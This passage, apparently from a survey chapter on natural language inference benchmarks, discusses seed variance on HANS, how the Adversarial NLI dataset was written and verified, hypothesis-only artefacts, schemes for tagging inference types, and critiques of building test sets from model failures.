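| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, shortcut wrong: overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – of which subject-object swaps | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – of which passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| HANS, shortcut wrong: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, shortcut wrong: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

On MNLI, any two of the 100 runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526. They differed much more on HANS's overlap pairs, where they ranged from almost total failure to slightly better than guessing. The 0 per cent on subject-object swaps in the original HANS paper came from one BERT model, and another run could have scored 50 or 60 per cent. The poor results on passives and subsequences are much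 more dependable, because no run did well on them.

These results suggest that MNLI does not determine whether a model learns to use word order, so small chance differences in training decide it. McCoy and colleagues think many different solutions fit the training data about equally well, and they propose either models with stronger built-in preferences or training sets that cover more phenomena. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the runs fall into two groups, one that uses syntax with some success and one that treats sentences almost as bags of words. The groups occupy separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

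This variation makes HANS studies with few runs unreliable. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 12/√3, or about 7 points. The difference between the averages of two training methods, each run three times, has a standard error of about 10 points. An apparent improvement of 10 points could therefore be due to chance.

The problem persisted in 2026, when Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base on MNLI three times as a baseline. It averaged 84.6 per cent on MNLI but 9.5 per cent on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. They also tried a product of experts, the method Mathew adapted, but replaced the hypothesis-only model with a simple model of known shortcuts. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

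| Model | Overlap, not entailed (%) | Subsequence, not entailed (%) | Constituent, not entailed (%) | All of HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

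BERT's improvement on overlap pairs is too large to be luck, but its size is very uncertain because the three runs scored 37, 51 and 75 per cent. The baseline of 9.5 per cent is well below the average of 28 per cent in the 100 earlier runs. Chance and differences in the training settings, such as a much larger batch size, may each explain part of that gap.

RoBERTa-base has nearly the same architecture as BERT-base and was trained on the same MNLI examples, but it scored 80.5 per cent on the overlap pairs without any special training. The main difference is that it was pretrained on far more text. Pretraining can therefore largely make up for MNLI's lack of counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. RoBERTa still relied partly on the shortcut, though. It failed on most of the subsequence pairs, and when Ravuru and Srivastava edited the overlap out of MNLI pairs, its probability for "entailment"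 fell as BERT's had.

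## Adversarial NLI: examples written to fool a model

People wrote the ANLI examples against a live model and saw which ones it got wrong, whereas builders of challenge sets have to guess in advance which shortcuts models use. Nie, Williams and colleagues, who describe the collection in *Adversarial NLI*, wanted a benchmark they could renew, because GLUE had not lasted as long as its users hoped. Once models mastered one round of examples, writers could start another round against the improved models.

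### How writers and verifiers made an example

ANLI's writers worked on Mechanical Turk, as SNLI's had. Each job followed the same steps:

1. The writer receives a premise and a target label. The instructions phrase the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that deserves the target label but that the model might get wrong.
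3. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the writer tries again with the same premise and label, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. If it chose another label, the writer explains why the model probably failed, and the job ends.
5. Two other workers check each pair that fooled the model. If they disagree with each other, a third breaks the tie.

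The premise of one first-round pair was a Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist and newspaper editor, which lists some of his employers and ends by mentioning his assassination. The target label was entailment, and the writer's hypothesis was "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model, BERT, predicted "neutral". The writer explained that an assassination requires another person and that the model had probably not recognised the phrase "laid waste". Both verifiers chose entailment, so the pair was eligible for testing and went into the round's development set.

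The writer's explanation is only a guess. BERT may have misinterpreted the idiom, or it may have missed the single word "assassination" at the end of a long passage. Trying the same sentence with "killed" would help to tell these apart, but the writer's task ends once the model gets an example wrong. The wording is also unusual, since people normally speak of laying waste to a city or a country. Writers earned a bonus for every verified error, which encouraged such inventiveness.

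What happens to a pair depends on how the model and the verifiers judged it:

| Outcome | Where the pair goes |
|---|---|
| The model chose the target label | Training set only |
| The model was wrong, and the verifiers confirmed the writer's label | Training, development or test set |
| The model disagreed with the writer, and two verifiers agreed on a label other than the writer's | Training set only |
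| The verifiers reached no agreement | Discarded |

The development and test sets therefore contain only verified errors of the adversary model, while the training set also contains everything it got right.

### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies |
| Adversary's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
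| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, RTE |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the writer (%) | 29.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Verified model errors (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Median number of tries | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In all, ANLI has 162,865 training pairs, 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs. In round 2, Nie and colleagues added FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, to the adversary's training data. From that round on, they also trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

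RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT, with the rate of verified errors falling from 18.3 to 8.1 per cent. The small rise in round 3 probably comes from the new kinds of text, because the rate on Wikipedia premises alone fell further, to 6.9 per cent.

Verification mattered more as the models improved. About 38 per cent of the model's apparent errors failed the check in round 1, and about half did in rounds 2 and 3. This is expected, since a disagreement between a writer and a better model is more likely to be the writer's mistake. Without the check, many of the test labels would have been wrong or doubtful. The check seems to have worked well. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert who reviewed all 3,200 development pairs disagreed with the gold label for 3.3 per cent of pairs in round 1, 2.5 per cent in round 2 and 2.2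 per cent in round 3.

The error rates also imply that most of the training examples never fooled a model. They correspond to roughly 16,000 verified errors, of which 6,400 went into the development and test sets. That left fewer than 10,000 for training, or about 6 per cent of the training pairs. When Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, models trained on verified errors performed much better than those trained on unverified examples, especially in the later rounds.

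### Results

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Asterisks mark the scores of adversary models on their own rounds.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
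| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

BERT scored 0 on round 1 because the test contains only pairs that this BERT had already got wrong. RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on the same two datasets, got 47.6 per cent of them right. The adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 scored about 20 per cent on their own rounds. They could score above 0 because each pair had to fool only one copy of RoBERTa. Their scores were still well below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing, so Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models.

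RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 per cent on the three rounds, compared with 91.0 on MNLI. XLNet, a similarly strong model that the annotators had not tried to fool, scored higher than RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3 but lower on MNLI, so such a test may not rank models fairly.

ANLI can still show differences between models that SNLI does not. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that a graph-based model trailed ordinary text models by at most about 2 points on SNLI but by 9 to 14 on ANLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found ANLI challenging even for the largest models it compared.

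### Writers the models had never seen

Geva and colleagues had shown that models can learn the habits of individual annotators, so Nie and colleagues kept some annotators' examples out of the training set and scored their test pairs separately. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7 per cent on the whole test set and 49.7 per cent on the pairs by these unseen annotators. BERT scored 49.3 and 44.2, and XLNet scored 55.1 and 52.0.

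There is reason to take these differences seriously, although Nie and colleagues call them negligible. When RoBERTa had trained only on SNLI and MNLI, it scored about the same on the whole test (31.1 per cent) as on the unseen writers' pairs (31.4 per cent). The gap appeared only after training on ANLI, probably because the models had learned some habits of the people who wrote their training data. The true gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers must also be larger than 3 to 5 points, because the whole test includes the unseen writers' pairs.

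### What training on ANLI improves

Adding ANLI to the training data made little difference to scores on the standard benchmarks. RoBERTa stayed at 92.6 per cent on SNLI and rose from 90.8 to 91.0 on MNLI, while BERT lost just under a point on each. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI already beat the previous records cited by Nie and colleagues, so ANLI contributed little to the new records they report on both datasets.

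In a fairer comparison, which held the amount of training data constant, Nie and colleagues replaced 163,000 of the 943,000 SNLI and MNLI training pairs with ANLI pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on the two standard benchmarks changed by at most 0.1 points, while its accuracy on ANLI's development sets rose from 48.0 to 73.3 per cent in round 1, from 24.8 to 42.4 in round 2 and from 31.1 to 40.5 in round 3. More ordinary pairs were evidently no longer useful at that scale, and RoBERTa learned something from the adversarial pairs that it did not learn from SNLI and MNLI.

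How far this extends beyond ANLI is less clear. Nie and colleagues also ran their models on SNLI-Hard and on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues:

| Test | RoBERTa without ANLI (%) | RoBERTa with ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Antonymy | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Length mismatch | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
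| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The paper lists antonymy, numerical reasoning, negation and word overlap as the tests on which ANLI training appears particularly useful. These figures support that claim only for antonymy and numerical reasoning. The large gain on numerical reasoning plausibly comes from ANLI's hypotheses, which contain numbers far more often than MNLI's do. But it may not reflect better arithmetic, because Nie and colleagues tuned every model on the development part of each stress test, and Liu and colleagues had found that three simple rules solve most of the numerical test.

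### RoBERTa without the premises

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with and without the premises.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Premise and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| All | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
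| SNLI, MNLI | Premise and hypothesis | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| SNLI, MNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| ANLI | Premise and hypothesis | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| ANLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

Among models trained on all the data, the one that saw the premise scored 24 points higher than the hypothesis-only model in round 1, but only 2.6 points higher in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. Each score in rounds 2 and 3 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the leads in those rounds could be due to chance. The hypothesis-only scores in all three rounds are 9 to 16 points above random guessing, which is far too much to be due to chance. The calculation used earlier for fastText implies that the hypothesis alone reveals the label in about 25, 19 and 14 per cent of the pairs in rounds 1, 2 and 3, compared with 57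 per cent in SNLI.

These cues come from ANLI's own training data. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI, and *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports the same for models trained on several smaller datasets. This is because every adversary had trained on SNLI and MNLI, so a hypothesis containing one of their cues for the right label was unlikely to fool it. A hypothesis with a cue the adversary had not learned still could. Feng and colleagues describe a similar weakness in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected its answers to defeat classifiers given only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, later solved SWAG easily.

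### Two readings of the near-tie

In rounds 2 and 3, models given the full example scored about the same as models given only the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues considered whether this was because the test was very hard or because the training data were poor. To check the training data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored 86.3 per cent on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on the much larger SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the training data were good and that the test was so hard that the best models could not beat a guess from the hypothesis alone. They acknowledged that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses.

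Their check shows that ANLI's training data can teach ordinary NLI, although RoBERTa's better pretraining must account for part of the match with BERT. It does not show where the full model's correct answers on rounds 2 and 3 came from. The rival explanation is that ANLI has artefacts of its own, and that the full model's score above chance comes largely from them. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained hypothesis-only models on ten NLI datasets and found such cues in all ten, including the datasets designed to avoid them. On ANLI as a whole, their model scored 14.7 points higher than always guessing the most common label, a smaller margin than on SNLI (37.8) or MNLI (about 24).

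Saxon and colleagues also compared individual answers on round 3, where their hypothesis-only model scored 48.1 per cent and their full model 49.8. If both models relied on the same cues, they should be right on mostly the same pairs. Both were right on only about 27 per cent of the pairs (the paper's agreement figures imply about 30), while two unrelated models with these accuracies would both be right on 24 per cent by chance. The hypothesis-only model was right and the full model wrong on about 21 per cent.

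So the premise changed many of the full model's answers, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong. This is plausible because the test pairs were selected for having fooled a model that was given the premise. A similar model is likely to get the same premises wrong, whereas a hypothesis-only model never receives them and so can't be misled by them. The results for RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI are consistent with this explanation. Adding the premise lowered its accuracy from 29.4 to 25.4 per cent on round 2 and from 32.2 to 22.1 per cent on round 3.

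This evidence counts against the simplest version of the rival interpretation, that the full model ignores the premise. The model may still rely on cues in the hypothesis when a premise is too difficult. The 27 per cent overlap also needs a control, because two hypothesis-only models trained with different random seeds might not agree very closely either. The low overlap with the full model would mean much more if those two models were both right on 40 per cent of the pairs than if they were both right on only 30 per cent.

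A more direct test would be to edit the premises, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for SNLI, in ANLI pairs that the hypothesis-only model labels correctly. For example, changing the premise of the Mora García pair so that the journalist dies peacefully in his sleep would turn the entailment into a contradiction. A full model that relied on cues in the hypothesis would tend to keep the old label. A model that had trouble with difficult premises would change its label more often, though sometimes to a wrong one. Using random premises, as Elazar and colleagues did, would take less work but be a cruder test. Neither study included ANLI.

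### Whether writing against a model removes artefacts

ANLI alone cannot show whether its procedure reduces artefacts, because nobody wrote hypotheses for the same premises without a model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They gave ten long premises to three groups of workers for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, one against a fixed RoBERTa, and one against a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Each group produced 11,000 hypotheses, each labelled entailed or not entailed.

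| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Share of the more common label (%) | 58.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Difference (points) | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Entailments among pairs with very high word overlap (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that adversarial data contain fewer artefacts, which the first row supports. However, part of the drop comes from more evenly balanced labels. The hypothesis-only model's advantage over always guessing the more common label shrank by only 2 points with the retrained adversary and 4 points with the fixed one. Having a model in the loop therefore weakened the cues in the hypotheses somewhat but left most of them in place.

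The adversarial data had a clearer benefit for training. Experts wrote a separate test about the same ten premises, without a model. On this test, RoBERTa made 26 per cent fewer errors after training on the retrained-adversary data than after training on the data written without a model, although the latter worked best for the first four rounds. On HANS and MNLI, all three kinds of data gave similar results.

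More recent work replaces human writers with a language model. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a language model generates the hypotheses, several models check them, and the system learns which kinds of failure are most useful for retraining the target model. This makes new rounds much easier to produce, but Proebsting and Poliak found stronger cues in hypotheses written by language models than in those written by people. A hypothesis-only baseline is therefore at least as necessary for automated collections as it was for ANLI.

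## Which kinds of inference fool models

ANLI's writers guessed in their own words why each pair had fooled the model, but free-form answers are hard to count. For *Adversarial NLI*, a linguist therefore tagged 500 development pairs from each round, using six types of inference. All of these pairs had fooled that round's adversary model, so the tags cover only examples the model got wrong.

### ANLI's six types

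The table gives an example of each type and the percentage of each round's pairs with that tag. Some of the examples come from a later analysis by Williams and colleagues. A pair can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type | Premise (shortened) → hypothesis | Correct label (model's answer) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | John Fox is 63. → He is under 60. | Contradiction (entailment) | 38 | 32 | 10 |
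| Reference and names | Tim could not get through to his student and had to give up on him. → Tim gave up on her. | Contradiction (entailment) | 13 | 20 | 18 |
| Standard | Uphill putts are easier than downhill ones. → Uphill putts are simple. | Neutral (entailment) | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| Lexical | Dan burned the steak. → The steak cooked for too long or at too high a temperature. | Entailment (neutral) | 13 | 21 | 27 |
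| Tricky | Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. → He gave some of it. | Contradiction (entailment) | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| Reasoning and facts | A biker collided with a lamppost. → The lamppost was stationary. | Entailment (neutral) | 53 | 59 | 63 |

The standard type covers negation, comparison, cause and effect, and words such as "and". The tricky type covers wordplay, rearranged syntax, and what a writer implies but doesn't state.

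Logically, Greg did give some of the information, so the model's answer was defensible. The gold label is correct only if "some" implies "not all". GLUE's diagnostic set uses the literal reading instead, and labels "everyone has a set of principles" as entailing "someone has a set of principles". A model that followed either convention consistently would get items wrong on the other test.

Two of the round 3 figures are uncertain because the paper's table and text disagree. The table gives 10 per cent for numerical inference and 27 for lexical, while the text gives 17 and 31. The table's averages over the three rounds, 27 for numerical and 22 for lexical, fit a round 3 figure of 10 for numerical and 31 for lexical, but a later count of all the round 3 development pairs put the numerical share at 20 per cent.

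### A finer scheme

That later count comes from *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, in which Williams and colleagues extended the tagging to all 3,200 development pairs. They merged the standard and lexical types into one, called "basic", and divided the types into 40 finer tags. Three researchers drew up the tags after reading round 1 pairs independently, and one linguist then spent several hundred hours applying them. The linguist used a tag only if a person would need to consider that phenomenon to reach the correct label. For example, a pair with "not" in the hypothesis got the negation tag only if the label depended on that word.

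This rule makes the tags more informative than those from a keyword search, but also more subjective. To measure how subjective they are, a second linguist tagged 300 of the pairs again. The two linguists counted as agreeing on a tag for a pair if both used it or neither did. If one uses a tag on a share *p* of the pairs and the other on a share *q*, they would agree by chance on a share *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The last column shows this chance agreement, calculated from the published counts. All figures are percentages.

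| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 | 88.6 | 55 |
| Basic | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 | 69.2 | 51 |
| Reference | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 | 64.5 | 52 |
| Tricky | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 64.5 | 56 |
| Reasoning | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 59.1 | 54 |

Average agreement was 72 per cent for the broad types and 91 per cent for the finer tags. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50 per cent, but that is too low for rare tags. Two people who each apply a tag to 5 per cent of pairs at random will agree about 90 per cent of the time.

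Reasoning is the most common type and the least reliably tagged. One linguist used it on 176 of the 300 pairs and the other on 226, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. For its largest subtype, facts, the counts were 61 and 174. The same linguist tagged all three rounds, so the rise in reasoning's share across rounds is more trustworthy than the share itself, but the rise is only 5.5 points in the full count. The share of tricky pairs fell in the full count, which does not support the original paper's conclusion that the round 3 adversary was more susceptible to tricky inferences.

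### Why shares are not error rates

A type's share of the failures depends on how often writers tried it as well as on how often it worked. Suppose writers make 1,150 attempts in one round and 500 in the next, each attempt involves a single type, and the model's error rate for each type stays the same:

| Type | Error rate | First round: attempts | First round: errors | Second round: attempts | Second round: errors |
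|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 10% | 500 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Tricky | 40% | 50 | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| Facts | 5% | 600 | 30 | 200 | 10 |

Each round yields 100 errors, so the error counts are also percentages of the test set. Numerical pairs make up 50 per cent of the first test set, although tricky inferences are four times as likely as numerical ones to fool the model. In the second round, writers have noticed that tricky inferences work and try them more often, so the numerical share falls to 10 per cent even though the model has not improved on numbers.

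To recover the error rate for a type, one needs its share of the attempts:

error rate for a type = overall error rate × (share of errors ÷ share of attempts)

For numerical pairs in the first round, this gives 8.7 × (50 ÷ 43.5), or 10 per cent. ANLI's papers do not report what share of attempts each type made up. Researchers could estimate these shares by tagging a random sample of ANLI's training set by type, since it includes the attempts that failed to fool the model. Verifiers did not check the labels on those failed attempts, so some would need relabelling first.

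The fall in ANLI's numerical share, from 40.8 to 20.3 per cent in the full count, probably has another cause, the change in source text. All the premises in rounds 1 and 2 come from Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates, but in round 3 only 200 of the 1,200 development pairs come from there. Williams and colleagues found the numerical tag on 39.7 per cent of Wikipedia pairs, compared with 17.2 per cent of news pairs, 10.5 per cent of pairs from how-to guides and 3.5 per cent of fiction pairs. Of the roughly 873 Wikipedia pairs with the tag, 793 belong to rounds 1 and 2, which leaves about 80 of the 200 in round 3, or 40 per cent. The numerical share therefore did not fall among Wikipedia pairs, and the overall drop is no evidence that later adversaries had become better with numbers.

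### Which types later models get wrong

Williams and colleagues also tested models on the tagged pairs, which measures difficulty more directly, though still only on pairs selected because they had fooled an adversary. The five strongest models (RoBERTa, BART, XLNet, ELECTRA and ALBERT) had been trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that these five assigned to the correct label.

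| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 73 | 55 | 52 | 61 |
| Basic | 74 | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| Reference | 73 | 52 | 50 | 56 |
| Tricky | 67 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| Reasoning | 71 | 52 | 51 | 57 |

Across the three rounds combined, tricky inferences were the hardest type only for ALBERT, the best model overall, although the paper describes them as the hardest for all models. Reference was hardest for RoBERTa, BART and XLNet, and reasoning for ELECTRA, mostly by margins of a point or two. Tricky pairs were the hardest in rounds 1 and 2 but not in round 3. The round made a much bigger difference than the type of inference, and numerical pairs look easiest overall partly because so many of them come from round 1, the easiest round.

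The ranking also depends on the models tested. In the 2020 preprint of the same study, Williams and colleagues tested different, generally weaker models and found that reference was the hardest type. They listed wordplay among the hardest finer tags, but the 2022 version lists it among the rare tags that models handled fairly well.

The most informative results in the 2022 version are for finer tags that are both common and difficult. Facts, coreference, negation and changes in syntax each appear in roughly a tenth or more of the development pairs, yet models did badly on them, so a shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain the errors. Models also struggled with counting and idioms, but these are rare, so more training examples might help. All the models date from 2018 to 2020, so these results do not describe current systems.

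### ANLI's types and GLUE's categories

GLUE's categories were defined before its examples were written, while ANLI's types were defined afterward, from existing examples. The two schemes include many of the same kinds of inference but group them differently. The table uses the finer tags of Williams and colleagues to describe ANLI's types in more detail.

| ANLI type | Nearest GLUE categories | Separate tag in ANLI's scheme only | Separate tag in GLUE's scheme only |
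|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Logic (numbers/intervals) | Ages, counting, numbers used as names | – |
| Reference and names | Predicate-argument structure (coreference), lexical semantics (named entities) | Family relations | – |
| Standard | Logic (negation, conjunction, conditionals) | Comparatives, idioms, cause and effect | Monotonicity, double negation, universal and existential quantification |
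| Lexical | Lexical semantics | – | Redundancy, symmetry |
| Tricky | Predicate-argument structure, lexical semantics (factivity) | Wordplay, exhaustification | Restrictivity, intersectivity, coordination scope |
| Reasoning and facts | Knowledge | Plausibility, parts and wholes | – |

Exhaustification means reading a list or description as complete. In one pair from round 2 that depends on it, the premise defines a melee weapon as one for fighting at close quarters and contrasts it with ranged weapons, which work from further away. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered entailment. This pair has no GLUE tags, so the last column applies GLUE's definitions to it.

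| Step in the inference | ANLI's tag | GLUE's tag |
|---|---|---|
| "Good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" is false if either half is false | Standard: conjunction | Logic: conjunction |
| The definition gives the only use of melee weapons | Tricky: exhaustification | None |
| A weapon made for close combat is a poor choice at a distance | Reasoning: facts | Knowledge: common sense |

The step most open to doubt is the assumption that a melee weapon is useless at a distance, which the premise never states. GLUE's scheme has no tag for this step, and one of the three verifiers chose neutral.

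Neither set of tags explains the model's mistake. Nearly every content word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so the model may have followed the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for. Williams and colleagues left word overlap out of their scheme because a program can measure it. Their tags record what a person needs to find the right label, which may not be why the model chose the wrong one.

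### Tagging ordinary NLI data

In *TaxiNLI*, Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020) tagged 10,071 MNLI pairs to find out which inferences ordinary NLI data require. They used 15 categories, grouped as linguistic, logical or knowledge-based. They dropped planned categories for counting and arithmetic because a pilot study found hardly any such pairs in SNLI or MNLI. By contrast, about 40 per cent of the development pairs in ANLI's first two rounds involve numbers.

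Two annotators without specialist training in linguistics or logic applied the categories after individual coaching. On 600 pairs that both tagged, their average Fleiss's kappa was 0.23. Joshi and colleagues call this reasonable, but it is low, so their results for single categories are rough. BERT was right more often on pairs tagged as syntactic or as negation, and wrong more often on pairs that required causal reasoning or world knowledge. Conditionals and coreference also seemed difficult, but their effects were not statistically significant.

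Negation was easy for BERT on MNLI but among the hardest of the common tags on ANLI, probably because a large proportion of MNLI's negation pairs are contradictions, so a model can answer many of them correctly from the word "not" alone. ANLI has few such pairs because its annotators wrote examples to fool models that had already learned MNLI's cues.

Chen and Gao (2022) built *CURRICULUM* from 36 existing datasets, each representing one phenomenon, rather than tagging a single dataset. They converted the datasets that were not already in NLI form, then ran four tests. The table gives the results for models trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

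| Test | Results on the 36 phenomena |
|---|---|
| No further training | Better than chance on 28, with a correlation above 0.5 between predicted and correct labels on 10 |
| Further training on up to 1,000 examples per label | High accuracy on about 23, no significant improvement on 9 |
| Comparison with a hypothesis-only model | Both accurate on 12, only the full model accurate on 11, no significant gain over hypothesis-only on 13 |
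| Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones, and the reverse | Success in both directions on 8, failure on 21 |

The third test casts doubt on some of the success in the second. Of the 23 phenomena on which the model became accurate, a hypothesis-only model was also accurate on 12, so cues in the hypotheses may explain the success on those 12. The model clearly needed the premise on only the other 11, fewer than a third of the total.

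For the fourth test, Chen and Gao measured how much easier the text of an example makes its label to predict:

ease = log₂ ( *p* / *q* )

Here *p* is the probability that a model trained on the text gives to the correct label, and *q* is the probability from a model trained on the same labels with blank inputs. If *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, the ease is 0.85. If *p* is 0.25 instead, the ease is −1, because the text has made the correct label seem less likely to the model. On a dataset about relations between things, a model trained and tested on the easy half of the examples scored 83 per cent, and one trained and tested on the hard half scored 98 per cent. Accuracy was 38 per cent when the model trained on easy examples was tested on hard ones, and 53 per cent when the model trained on hard examples was tested on easy ones. Each model had evidently learned something specific to its half rather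 than a general skill.

By contrast, all four combinations scored 99 per cent on negation. That result comes from one dataset, and models from the same broad family did badly on ANLI's negation pairs.

### The case for one set of categories

AL Jallad and colleagues compare their proposed common hierarchy to the ISO standards used in industry. A shared hierarchy would let developers compare a model's weaknesses across several diagnostic suites. Joshi and colleagues add that existing categories overlap and mix different things. ANLI's "tricky" type, for example, includes both rearranged syntax and a writer's intentions, so a developer cannot tell from a low score which problem to fix. They also say that GLUE has no category for time, but this is wrong, since its logic category includes one. A shared list of categories would make such mistakes less likely.

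Williams and colleagues, however, argue that a scheme should be at least partly tailored to its task. For example, a category for arithmetic is essential for ANLI but nearly empty for MNLI. Categories can also depend on the language. The Arabic suite ALUE has a tag for topicalization (moving a phrase to the front of a sentence to make it the topic), which GLUE's list doesn't include. A fixed list might also discourage researchers from looking for phenomena that nobody has named yet. Williams and colleagues found exhaustification, which they describe as wholly new to their scheme, by reading what ANLI's writers had produced.

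A more serious difficulty is that scores would not be comparable even if the test sets used the same category names. Models find negation easy in MNLI and hard in ANLI, and they score nearly perfectly on it in Chen and Gao's collection after a little training, although the category has the same name in all three. AL Jallad and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their own comparison leaves out the difficulty of the language and the range of topics. Annotators would also have to apply the categories consistently, but two linguists working from the same guidelines could barely agree on when an inference requires reasoning.

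Researchers could get most of the benefit from a looser arrangement, in which they compare results across broad categories but keep finer tags suited to each dataset. The tag hierarchy from Williams and colleagues allows this, and they also publish a table that matches their tags to those of earlier schemes. To compare difficulty across test sets, researchers would still have to run the same models on all of them and check each category for cues that give away the label.

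## Whether a test set chosen by model failure can rank models

People use benchmarks mainly to decide which of several models is better. ANLI's test sets contain only examples that a particular model got wrong, and such a test may be harder on some models than on others. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that selecting examples by model failure is therefore the wrong way to replace a saturated benchmark. Bowman helped create SNLI, MNLI and GLUE. He and Dahl accept that models have saturated such benchmarks and exploit their artefacts, but they think researchers should fix those faults directly.

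### The argument against selecting by failure

Bowman and Dahl object to any procedure that starts with a supply of candidate examples and keeps those that one or more models get wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The adversary model already has some of the skills a task requires. Examples that need only those skills rarely make it fail, so few of them enter the test set.
2. A new model may make mistakes that the adversary does not make. The examples that would expose them are ones the adversary got right, so they never enter the test set either.
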